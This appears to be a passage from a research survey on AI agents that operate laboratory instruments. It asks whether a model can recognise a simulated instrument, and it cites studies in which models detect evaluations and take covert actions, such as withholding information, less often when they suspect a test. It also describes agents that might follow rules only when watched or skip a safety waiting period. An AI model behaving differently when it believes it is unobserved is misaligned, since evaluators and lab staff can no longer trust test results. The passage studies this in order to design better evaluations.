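Testing an agent in the laboratory without simulating first can be reasonable when a failed attempt uses up only one sample and no good simulator of the chemistry exists, but the equipment still needs firm limits. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ran the experiment from the instrument's computer, while a separate safety agent worked from maximum voltages and powers that people had set and checked. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes much of the autonomy in such laboratories to reliable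 schedulers, calibrated instruments and specialised error handling, so the same model could perform quite differently in a laboratory without them.

### Could the model recognise the simulator?

A language model might work out that the instrument is simulated and behave differently as a result. The ARES policy can exploit a simulator's quirks, but it has no concept of a test, whereas a language model has learned about tests from its training text. A simulated laboratory may also contain many clues that it is not real, such as identical repeat measurements, instant replies or a file dated last month.

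Some models can recognise tests fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The human comparison group reached 92 per cent. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of agents using tools, the more relevant case for instruments, than on ordinary conversations.

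Recognizing a test affects the result only if it changes what the model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested OpenAI models for covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The team found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. In that setting, the tests understated how often the models would have acted covertly if they had believed the situation was real.

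An agent that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules more carefully than usual and be wrongly cleared to operate the instrument. Or it may skip a waiting period because it thinks no real sample is at risk, and fail a test that it would have passed in the laboratory.

None of the instrument studies described here reports measuring whether a model recognises that it is in a simulation, or how that recognition affects its behaviour. The closest result is from Wan and Zhu, who told Claude Opus 5.5 on four tasks that the laboratory was simulated and that it could exploit any weakness. Their system blocked all nine attempts to exploit one. This tested the simulator's defences, but because the model was told about the simulation and allowed to cheat, it doesn't show whether the model would have recognised the simulation or what it would have done unprompted.

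Liu and colleagues ran an agent on both a real and a replayed instrument, but the instructions and injection limits differed, so comparing those runs wouldn't show whether the agent can recognise a simulator or behaves differently when it does. A better experiment would give the agent the same task and limits on both, and measure recognition by asking it after each run how likely the instrument was to be real. To measure the effect on behaviour, the team could remove clues from half of the simulated runs, for example by adding realistic delays and current dates, while keeping the measurements the same. If the agent made more forbidden requests or skipped more checks in those runs, the original simulator had been making it look safer than it was. The delays could also change the agent's behaviour, so the team should test the effect of changing only the dates.
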